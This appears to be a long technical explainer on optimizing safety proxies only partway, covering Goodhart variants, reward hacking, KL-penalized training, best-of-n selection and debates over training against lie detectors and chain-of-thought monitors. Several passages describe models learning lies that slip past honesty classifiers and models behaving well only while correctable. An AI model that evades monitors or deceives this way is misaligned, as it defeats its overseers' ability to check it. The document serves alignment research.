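# Optimizing a safety proxy only partway: early stopping, KL penalties, selection caps and thresholds

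## What it means to optimize a safety proxy only partway

A safety proxy is a score that stands in for a safety property nobody can measure directly. AI developers use proxies such as classifiers that flag lies, ratings from a second model, and counts of rule violations on a test set. Developers optimize a proxy only partway when they train or select a model for a high score but deliberately stop short of the highest score they could reach.

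Suppose a team has a chat model and an honesty classifier. The model answers questions from a company's staff, with internal notes in its prompt. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) introduces a dataset for experiments of this kind. In one example, the notes record that an app recommended age-inappropriate content to underage users on 1 September, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The model could report the incident, or deny it and mention a 12% rise in usage. The classifier uses the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, to estimate how likely the answer is to be deceptive. The team can reward the model for answers that pass the classifier, and has to decide how far to optimize for that reward.

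An answer can pass the detector by being truthful or by being a lie that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave gave a truthful answer a reward of 1, a detected lie −1, and an undetected lie 2, because they assumed that raters who don't notice a lie often prefer it to the truth. A lie with probability p of detection therefore earns 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p on average, which is more than the truth earns whenever p is below one third. Training can produce either honest answers or lies that this particular detector is bad at catching, and Cundy and Gleave got both outcomes, depending on the training conditions. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its success during training.

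### The basic terms

The target is the property the team cares about, here whether the model's answers are honest. Many papers call it the "true reward" or "gold reward". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap of an output as its true reward minus its proxy reward. Most of what goes wrong under optimization comes from searching for outputs where this gap is large and negative.

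A held-out measure is a second measure of the target that the team uses to check the first but does not optimize. Cundy and Gleave used a separate language model, GPT-4o, to judge the finished model's answers, after finding that it agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Such a judge is also a proxy, but it has the advantage that the model was not trained to satisfy it.

A policy is a model seen as a probability distribution over outputs. For a given question, it assigns a probability to each possible answer. The reference policy is the model before optimization, and distance is measured from the reference policy.

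Two more terms describe failure. Reward hacking is getting a high proxy score in a way that does not serve the target, such as phrasing a lie so that it slips past the classifier. Overoptimization is a stage of optimization, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime where raising the proxy strictly lowers the true reward. Reward hacking can occur without overoptimization, as when a model hacks the classifier on a few questions while its honesty still improves on average. A team that optimizes partway may knowingly accept some reward hacking to avoid overoptimization.

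### How training and selection apply pressure

Optimization pressure is how strongly a procedure favours high proxy scores. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, the proxy scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the better-scoring answers more likely. This cycle often repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. Each step starts from the policy the previous one produced, so small shifts accumulate, and the model can end up writing answers that the reference policy would almost never have written.

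Best-of-n selection doesn't change the model's weights. The model generates n answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The model could have produced any of these answers without selection, but rare answers with high scores become much more common. Suppose the proxy is a classifier, one answer in a thousand is a lie that gets a perfect score, and no other answer scores as high. With the same model and classifier, best-of-10 will pick such a lie about 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 will pick one about 63% of the time.

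### Measuring the distance

The usual measure of how far optimization has moved a policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose the reference policy answers the finance chief honestly with probability 0.6 and deceptively with probability 0.4, and training moves these to 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.365 − 0.139, about 0.23 nats. Perfect honesty would raise it to ln(1/0.6), about 0.51 nats. So a large change in behaviour can produce a small divergence, provided that the reference policy already behaved that way fairly often. If the policy instead settles on one strange answer that the reference policy gave once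 in a thousand times, the divergence is ln(1000), about 6.9 nats. The divergence reflects how rare the new behaviour was under the reference policy, not how harmful it is, so a limit on KL protects the target to the extent that proxy failures are rare under that policy.

Reinforcement learning commonly trains the policy to maximize its average proxy score minus β times its KL divergence, where β sets the size of the penalty. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute it as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which holds when no two outputs tie and gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. They also warn against using KL to compare methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. A small but well-aimed change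 can also alter behaviour substantially while keeping KL divergence low.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Whether optimizing a proxy only partway helps depends on the mechanism behind the collapse, which neither version gives. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, building on Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017).

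In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the target plus noise. If an honesty score mixes real honesty with accidents of phrasing, the top-scoring answers will tend to be both honest and lucky in their phrasing, so they will be less honest than their scores suggest. When target and noise are independent and normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that the share of any proxy gain that reaches the target is the target's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. With equal variances, a two-point gain in the proxy brings a one-point gain in the target. Because the target still improves, *Goodhart Taxonomy* advises taking the option with the highest proxy value, and limiting optimization would only give up some of the benefit. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat. Both descriptions fit, because the shortfall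 is always there but anyone who knows how the noise is distributed can discount the score for it.

Limits on optimization work best against extremal Goodhart, where the link between proxy and target holds over the ordinary range but fails outside it. For example, if careful caveats went with honesty in the classifier's training data, caveats would raise the score, and an optimized model could add them until its answers were useless to the user. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a geometric version in which proxy and target are positively correlated across scattered points, but every point outside a large circle around the centre has been removed. Among a moderate number of points, the one with the highest proxy value also has a good target value. If the number is enormous, that point lies near the very top of the circle, where the target is only average, because the boundary now determines the result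 instead of the correlation. Gao and colleagues expected this variant to be the main reason why the gold reward in their experiments rose and then fell. *Goodhart Taxonomy* proposes aiming for a high proxy value, but not one so high that it lies in a drastically different domain from the one where the proxy was learned.

Causal Goodhart arises when a proxy is correlated with the target but doesn't cause it. For example, honest answers might cite sources more often because careful writers are honest and also cite sources. Training a model to add citations would then produce more citations but no more honesty. Limiting the optimization reduces wasted effort and side effects, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that moderate interventions can do better than extreme ones, but a limit doesn't make the proxy cause the target. How the proxy is optimized matters more than how far. *Goodhart Taxonomy*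 points out that the problem disappears when one only chooses among existing cases by their proxy value. Selecting a well-cited answer from a model that hasn't been trained to cite can still favour careful answers, while training the model to cite may break the link between citations and care.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the metric. The case that worries safety researchers most is a model that behaves well while people can correct it and pursues something else once they can't. Its honesty scores would be excellent at every level of optimization pressure, so stopping earlier would not expose it. Limits on optimization still have some value, because *Goodhart Taxonomy* observes that an adversary can manipulate a few extreme cases more easily than all cases. But in one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, even weak selection by the adversary is enough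 to hijack the metric. Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to show adversarial Goodhart at all, so their curves provide little evidence about it.

A team rarely knows which variant it faces. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, caution that the four variants are candidate analogues for failures in language models, and that a symptom alone does not identify the mechanism. A held-out measure can fall because the model adds too many caveats or because it has learned to deceive, and the case for simply optimizing less is much stronger in the first situation.

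### Four ways to hold back

Stopping early means saving copies of the model during training and keeping one from before the held-out measure begins to fall. The proxy score may still be rising at that point, and the team gives up any further increase.

Developers can keep a policy close to a reference policy by penalizing its KL divergence from the reference or by capping that divergence. The policy can then raise its proxy score mostly by doing more often what the reference policy already did fairly often.

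Selecting weakly means picking the best of a few candidates, such as 4 instead of 4,000. A quantilizer does something similar by picking at random from the top fraction q of outputs, so an anomalous output with the highest score has no advantage over the rest of that group.

Aiming for a threshold means choosing a score that counts as good enough and giving no extra credit for scores above it. The threshold has to be modest, because aiming for one that almost no output reaches applies about as much selection pressure as maximizing the score.

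### Between full use and diagnosis only

All four methods assume that the team should optimize the proxy, but not as much as it could. People who have thought hard about safety classifiers dispute both assumptions.

One position is that the metric can be a training target like any other. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of models, gives the best arguments for this in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), though Nanda defends only the research and is unsure whether the practice would be good for the most advanced models. All training already optimizes some proxy for good behaviour, so Nanda sees no basic reason to allow this for a model's outputs but not its internals. Using internals may also make some things easier to specify, such as whether a model behaved well only because it was being watched. And the classifier doesn't have to be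 impossible to fool, because training will tend to settle on honesty if that is an easier way to a high score than evasion.

The opposite position is to use the metric only for diagnosis. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that developers should train on final outputs and never on the tools they use to see how a model reached them, because they rely on those tools to find out when something is wrong. A reply to Nanda's post argues that developers who train on outputs can still check the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) and then the model's internals. If they train on the internals and then find them clean, the model may be honest or its internals may be disguised, and there is nothing further upstream to check. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes the milder position in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought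 Monitorability* (2026) that, all else equal, developers should prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice".

A team that uses monitors only for diagnosis may miss the chance to train the model on lies that a good detector flags. The rule is also hard to follow. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed chains of thought to a training signal, one of which went unnoticed for a long time. Mowshowitz grants that any use of a monitor's findings that affects a later model applies a little pressure, and endorses OpenAI's advice to avoid *strong* pressure, which OpenAI gave after finding that light pressure helped at first.

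There are other compromises between fully optimizing a proxy and not training on it at all. Steven Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), accepts the argument against training on interpretability for today's language models, but makes an exception for designs in which the reward does not directly update the part of the system that the interpretability tool reads. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) proposes using some proxies for training and others for evaluation. Developers can do this and also limit how hard they optimize the training proxies. For example, the team with the honesty classifier could train lightly against it and check the result with a different kind of measure.

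Whether this works depends heavily on how far evasion carries over from one measure to the other. If a model that learns to evade one classifier also becomes harder to assess with the second measure, even light training reduces the team's ability to check the model. Nanda lists this as an open question.

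## Deciding whether partial optimization can help at all

Light training against an honesty classifier is worth the risk only if it makes the model more honest. That depends on the classifier's error, especially on whether the error is large on bad outputs. An output's proxy score is U = V + X, where V is the target and X is the error.

### Independent error

Regressional Goodhart is the case in which V and X are independent and both follow normal distributions. The average target among outputs with proxy score u is then

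E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[U]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If both variances are 1, best-of-16 picks outputs about 2.5 points above average on the proxy and 1.25 above average on the target. Raising the error variance to 9 cuts the target's share of the gain to a tenth, but no amount of noise makes it negative. Gao and colleagues also used the formula to infer that independent normal noise could not fully explain their results, because their gold reward fell at high proxy scores.

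A KL penalty doesn't change this. With a penalty coefficient of β, the optimal policy multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(U/β) and rescales. Since e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β), and V and X are independent, the distribution of V shifts exactly as it would if the team optimized V directly with the same penalty. The noise only adds divergence. With both variances at 1, β = 0.5 raises the average V by 2 and uses 4 nats of divergence, half of them on X.

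Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average target grows without bound as β goes to zero. Their statement needs a small correction because it counts exponential tails as light. If the error X has an exponential tail, the average of e^(X/β) becomes infinite once β is small enough, and no optimal policy exists. The result holds when both tails fall faster than any exponential, as normal tails do.

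### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. Kwa and colleagues show that when the reference policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

The construction shifts probability so that outputs scoring above some high score t occur with probability c/t. This raises the average score by about c or more, because these outputs contribute at least t · (c/t) = c. The KL divergence from the reference policy is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/p), where p is the reference policy's probability of scoring above t. For a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t increases.

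For example, suppose the reference policy's probability p of scoring above t is 1/t³. A new policy can raise the average proxy score by at least 10 points by scoring above 1,000 one time in a hundred, which requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Scoring above a million once in 100,000 outputs gives the same gain and requires only about 0.0003 nats. If the reference policy's scores followed a standard normal distribution instead, a 10-point gain would require at least 50 nats.

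If the heavy tail comes from the error and the target is light-tailed, the average proxy score can grow without bound while the average target value barely changes, because a policy very close to the reference in KL can't have a very different average for a light-tailed quantity. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They extend the result to language models whose reward depends only on the finished text, since a token-by-token policy can reproduce any distribution over texts. The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that an ordinary KL-penalized run would increase both the score and the divergence, which might still raise the target.

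The target in this result is no worse than before optimization, despite the name. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing is useless for the goal, from a strong one, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error determines which one holds.

Stopping partway also helps when the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the target. Kwa and colleagues consider a system that accepts only outputs whose proxy score U is above a threshold. At any finite threshold, accepted outputs have a higher average target value than unselected outputs, because with independent error a better output always has a better chance of passing. Under slightly stronger conditions on the tails, this gain approaches zero as the threshold goes to infinity.

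Kwa and colleagues checked how heavy the tails are in practice for two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They plotted both models' scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the plots looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

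Sampling gives little information about events rarer than one in several thousand, so they also searched for token strings that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and the chat model's log-probability of writing it was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of reward at a KL divergence of 13 nats, roughly that of best-of-1,700,000. Those two models therefore showed little sign of catastrophic Goodhart, though the search covered a tiny part of the space of strings. A classifier that outputs a probability between 0 and 1 avoids this failure because no policy can push its score to infinity. Training on the classifier's unbounded log-odds could bring the problem back.

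### Dependent error and the toy model

The reassuring result for light-tailed errors assumes that the proxy's error is independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues say this seems not to hold in practice. They suggest that dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall even though reward models look light-tailed, since outputs with large errors may have features that people dislike. An honesty classifier's error almost inevitably depends on whether the statement is honest, because a high honesty score is a large error when the statement is a lie.

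Natural ways of weakening the independence assumption don't work. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of the target. The target V is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Nearly all the highest proxy scores come from mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so the average target value stays low however hard one selects. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and finds strong Goodhart when the target is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed. It classes light-tailed error as benign, meaning that the target still rises without limit, but Kwa and colleagues' example shows that this can't hold for every kind of dependence.

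A toy model makes the problem easy to calculate with:

- For 999 outputs in 1,000, V and X are independent standard normal variables and U = V + X.
- The remaining one in 1,000 is a hack, with U = 8 and V = −5.

A hack therefore has an error of 13. The reference policy's average target is −0.005. The correlation between proxy and target is 0.66, compared with 0.71 if there were no hacks, so an ordinary validation test would hardly reveal them. The error also has no heavy tail. But an ordinary output almost never scores above 8, so best-of-n returns a hack whenever the sample contains one. Best-of-16 has an average target of about 1.15, but best-of-1,000 usually picks a hack and averages about −2.3.

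### One turning point, four regimes

In the toy model the target goes up and then down as n grows. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, set out to show that nothing more complicated can happen. They rank the reference policy's outputs by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and write r(u) for the target at rank u. Best-of-n picks rank u with density n·u^(n−1), so its average target is

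f(n) = ∫ r(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, over u from 0 to 1.

Their theorem states that for any bounded target, f either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. That leaves four regimes:

| Regime | Average target as selection strengthens | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises throughout | optimize as far as cost allows |
| Reward hacking | rises, then falls | stop at the peak |
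| Reward grokking | falls, then rises | don't optimize, or optimize very hard |
| Immediate decline | falls throughout | don't optimize |

Partial optimization is the best policy only in the second row. The pattern in that row is easy to produce. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. The true reward rose with n, then fell.

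As stated, though, the theorem is too strong. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. A counterexample is r(u) = 0.361u − 0.641u² + 0.333u³, for which f rises until about n = 2, falls until about n = 10, and then rises again. The theorem does hold if r switches between rising and falling at most once. The toy model meets this condition, because its average target climbs with proxy rank until the top thousandth and then drops to −5. With a messier proxy, a team that sees the target dip can't be sure that it has passed the only peak. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning algorithm, HedgeTune, relies on there being at most one peak.

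### Positive correlation is not enough

Checking that proxy and target are positively correlated can be a very unreliable way to rule out the case in the last row of the table if the check pools different prompts.

Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model answers each either plainly or with heavy caveats, with equal probability. On easy questions, a plain answer has a target value of 10 and a proxy score of 6, while a caveated answer has 9 and 7. On hard questions, a plain answer has a target value of 3 and a proxy score of 1, while a caveated answer has 2 and 2. Across all answers, the correlation between target and proxy is 0.94 because both are higher on easy questions. But best-of-n chooses between answers to the same question, where the worse answer always has the higher proxy score. The average target value therefore falls as soon as selection begins,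 from 6 without selection to 5.75 for best-of-2, and approaches 5.5 as n grows.

The effect of the first step of optimization depends on how the proxy and target are related within each prompt. Going from n = 1 to n = 2 changes the average target by exactly twice the covariance between the target and the proxy rank, computed for each prompt separately and then averaged. For the ideal KL-penalized policy with a large β, the change is approximately the within-prompt covariance between the target V and the proxy U, divided by β. If that covariance is positive, a small enough amount of optimization helps, but the covariance alone doesn't determine how small. Actual reinforcement learning shares weights between prompts and may not follow the ideal path.

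Khalaf and colleagues instead sort proxies into the four regimes by the slope of the target at the two ends of the ranking. The slope at the top determines what happens at very large n, but the slope at the bottom describes what happens at n below 1, which nobody would use because it favours low scores. The covariance is therefore a better guide to the early steps.

### Proxies that leave something out

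A proxy that accurately measures everything it covers can also do harm because of what it omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world where people value several attributes but resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another. The proxy covers only some of these attributes.

Their example is a recommendation system whose utility is the sum of four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, its utility is 16. Optimizing the proxy at first increases the two scarce attributes at the expense of the two plentiful ones, and utility peaks at 20 when all four are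 at 5. If optimization continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, utility falls to about 14.1, below where it began. If the system had instead started with 7 units each of revenue and engagement and 1 each of the others, optimizing the same proxy would have lowered utility from the first step.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, fully optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any given level, whichever optimization algorithm is used. Roughly, the conditions are that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that the attributes the proxy omits can fall low enough.

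They also show that in the worst case even a small step hurts, because an agent might sacrifice a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The best response is then to switch it off at once. Small steps do help under two conditions. The agent must put everything it takes from omitted attributes into the proxy, without waste. The proxy must also cover the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent. Every gain in the proxy then raises utility within some region around the starting point. Outside that region, the designer has to stop or choose a new proxy. Optimizing an honesty score is therefore most likely to help when a model is useful but often dishonest, and least likely to help when it is already honest but too cautious to be useful.

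### Very large outcome spaces

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when a badly chosen proxy would lead to catastrophe, rather than to the bad answers it usually produces in a chatbot. They consider agents that are rewarded for outcomes, however they bring them about, and that choose from an enormous number of outcomes. A robot with a random policy falls over and does little damage, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function rearranges the world for an arbitrary purpose. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set between the performance of these two robots, so the danger comes from pursuing the wrong goal competently.

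Their main theorem is a lower bound on how much information a safe proxy must contain. In a simple version, each outcome is safe with probability a and attainable with probability b, and the designer can't tell in advance which outcomes will be attainable. For a fully optimizing agent to end up with a safe outcome with probability s, the proxy must carry at least

(1/b) · [ s·log₂(s/a) + (1 − s)·log₂((1 − s)/(1 − a)) ]

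bits about the designer's preferences. The agent takes the highest-scoring outcome it can attain, so the proxy has to be right about the top of every menu the agent might face.

Whether this bound is an obstacle in practice depends on the numbers. With a = 1%, b = one in a million and s = 50%, it is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. For a coding agent that runs an energy grid, Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive bound by assuming that specifying one safe outcome takes terabytes and that the proxy needs millions or billions of such outcomes. The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so the agent can't use what it learns about one to predict another. They extend the theorem to clusters of similar outcomes and argue that the bound stays just as large, but this assumes that either all outcomes in a cluster are attainable or none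 are. An agent can usually reach some member of a cluster more easily than one particular member, which would shrink the bound.

The same paper also supports partial optimization with a result that Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can provide, there is some proxy of that size that, when optimized with a KL penalty at some positive level of pressure, produces a better policy than the best one chosen without any information. The only condition is that policies that look equally good in advance sometimes differ in quality. This shows that a useful combination of proxy and pressure exists, but not that a given proxy is part of one.

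### Checks to run before optimizing

The first check is the within-prompt covariance between the proxy and a held-out measure. To estimate it, developers can sample several answers from the reference policy for each of a few hundred prompts, score each answer on both measures, compute the covariance for each prompt, and then average across prompts. If the average is zero or negative, even light optimization is not justified.

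The highest-scoring outputs need a separate check, because a small random sample will usually miss them. In the toy model, 200 random outputs have only an 18% chance of including a hack, while 3,000 have a 95% chance. The team can sort the 3,000 by proxy score and read only the top few, because a hack scores 8 and the best ordinary outputs in a sample of that size score about 5. The same sample shows whether the scores have a heavy tail, and a deliberate search for high-scoring inputs can reach further into that tail than sampling can.

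It also helps to list the qualities the proxy doesn't measure, such as usefulness when the proxy is an honesty score, and to test whether the reference model already has too little of them. If it does, even slight optimization may do more harm than good.

The amount of data used to train a proxy limits how much optimizing it can improve the target. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* models target values as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ and proves that the target can gain at most σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}). K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the logarithm is about 6.4, so increasing the KL budget beyond 6.4 nats doesn't raise this limit. In practice, p is hard to estimate.

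Finally, the team should compare the likely result with leaving the model alone, because optimizing can be worthwhile even if it doesn't produce the best possible model. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use the value attained when nobody deploys an agent as their baseline. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than that baseline but causes no catastrophe, so they grade a loss by how far it lowers value from the baseline towards that of a world unrelated to human preferences. If an agent's mistakes could cause a large loss on this scale, good results on the other checks are weak evidence, because those checks all rely on outputs that the reference policy already produces.

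## Estimating how far a proxy can be pushed

If these checks come out well, light optimization should help, and the team then needs to know how much optimization would be too much. If it can measure the target, it can estimate this by optimizing the proxy only a little, recording how the target changes, and fitting a curve that predicts where the target will peak.

Gao and colleagues started this line of work. Collecting enough ratings from people to trace such curves would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a large reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer). This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90,000 of the labels to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimized language models against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

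### The curve and its peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and R(d) the rise in the average gold score. Gao and colleagues found that

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and this β is not the coefficient of a KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how fast the target rises at first and β how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, but they chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried with a finite slope there either extrapolated worse or needed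 an extra constant.

R peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd.

To estimate the constants, a team can divide each measured gain R by d. For best-of-n, plotting R/d against d should give a straight line with intercept α and slope −β. For reinforcement learning, the same holds for R/d against ln d. Suppose best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64 raise the target by 0.67, 0.99 and 1.15 standard deviations. The values of d are 0.80, 1.35 and 1.78, so R/d is 0.84, 0.73 and 0.64, which gives α = 1 and β = 0.2. The predicted peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to n of about 1,400. The predicted gain there is 1.25 standard deviations, and best-of-64 achieves 92% of it.

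Because the curve is flat near its peak, a rough estimate is often good enough. If the team had estimated β as 0.18 instead of 0.2, it would have chosen n = 6,100 and lost only about 1% of the available gain. Larger errors lose more, especially past the peak. At twice the peak's d (25 nats here), the whole gain is lost. Stopping at half the peak's d keeps three quarters of the gain and uses only a quarter of the KL divergence at the peak. Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to errors in β, because the location of its peak depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at 20 nats, and underestimating β by a tenth moves the predicted peak to 35 nats.

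Extrapolation also assumes that the proxy's failures build up gradually, and it can badly misplace the peak when they don't. In the toy model, fitting the best-of-n formula by least squares to the exact averages at n = 2, 4, 8 and 16 puts the peak at about 63 nats, but the real peak is at 2.8 nats, near n = 43. Hacks make up only a thousandth of outputs, so they are rarely selected when n is small but usually selected when n is large enough. A team should therefore inspect the highest-scoring outputs from a large sample before it trusts a curve fitted to small ones. Both formulas also allow only one peak, whereas the theorem of Khalaf and colleagues guarantees a single peak only if the target changes direction at most once as proxy rank rises.

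### What moves the peak

Larger proxies can be optimized further. With the policy and the data held fixed, Gao and colleagues found that β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the proxy grew. In reinforcement learning, they could treat α as constant. A developer can therefore fit the curve for a few small proxies and predict the peak for a larger one.

More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though α and β showed no clear trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Larger proxies didn't need much less data than smaller ones to pass this threshold, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may be an artefact of their set-up, because it contradicts some of their other internal results. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons did no better than one pass, but a single pass over 8,000 did much better.

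Retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons during optimization should move the peak further out. If the proxy is retrained at k equal intervals, α and β stay the same in each interval, and the distances covered add up to d, the reinforcement learning formula becomes d(α − β ln d + β ln k). Its peak is k times as far out, and the gain there is k times as large. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but didn't test it, and it must fail when k is large because the original formula breaks down over short distances.

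The effect of policy size is less clear. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If this held in general, a team could find the KL divergence at the peak with a small policy and use it for a large one.

More recent results make this look risky. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using a language model judge to pick the better of two drafts. When the judge reasoned before its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near training step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy near step 320. Two smaller policies were still close to their best when the recorded runs ended at about step 460. These peaks are measured in steps rather than nats,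 so they don't strictly contradict the earlier finding. But the larger policy in Gao and colleagues' experiment moved away from its reference more slowly, so it's hard to explain the early peaks by larger policies moving faster. A stopping step found on a small policy is therefore unsafe to reuse on a larger one.

The proxy's accuracy on a fixed test set is also a poor guide. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reasoned before giving a verdict with judges that gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the verdict-only judges trained policies to a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Even for a single judge, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy was better to train against than a later one with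 82.3%. A team choosing between two proxies would do better to run a short optimization against each than to compare their accuracy.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms train the policy without a reward model, adjusting it to favour the preferred answer in each pair of a fixed dataset. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these algorithms on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL constraint. The gold measure was how often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

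The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Loosely constrained runs did best after a quarter of the training data, then got worse. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, did about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. Since these last two formulas predict peaks in different places when extrapolated, a good fit to existing data doesn't show which prediction to trust.

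In these experiments, larger models were less prone to overoptimization, while the smallest overoptimized almost immediately. This differs from what Gao and colleagues saw, perhaps because a directly aligned model acts as its own reward model, so making it larger improves the proxy as well as the policy.

Rafailov and colleagues also looked for warning signs in the training statistics. Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy in telling preferred from rejected answers was clearly related to the win rate. They attribute the problem to the data, which many different policies can fit equally well. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the dataset prefers A to B once and B to A once. The loss is lowest whenever the policy treats A and B equally, even if it gives nearly all its probability to C, which nobody has rated.

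### How many comparisons a KL budget needs

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias give the limit that preference data places on the target's gain. They assume that target values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that a share p of responses is relevant to each prompt. In effect, p measures how well preference data carries over from one prompt to another. If p is 1, every comparison is relevant to every prompt.

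They also show that a policy can get close to the limit. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best achievable gain therefore grows like

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(pM)}),

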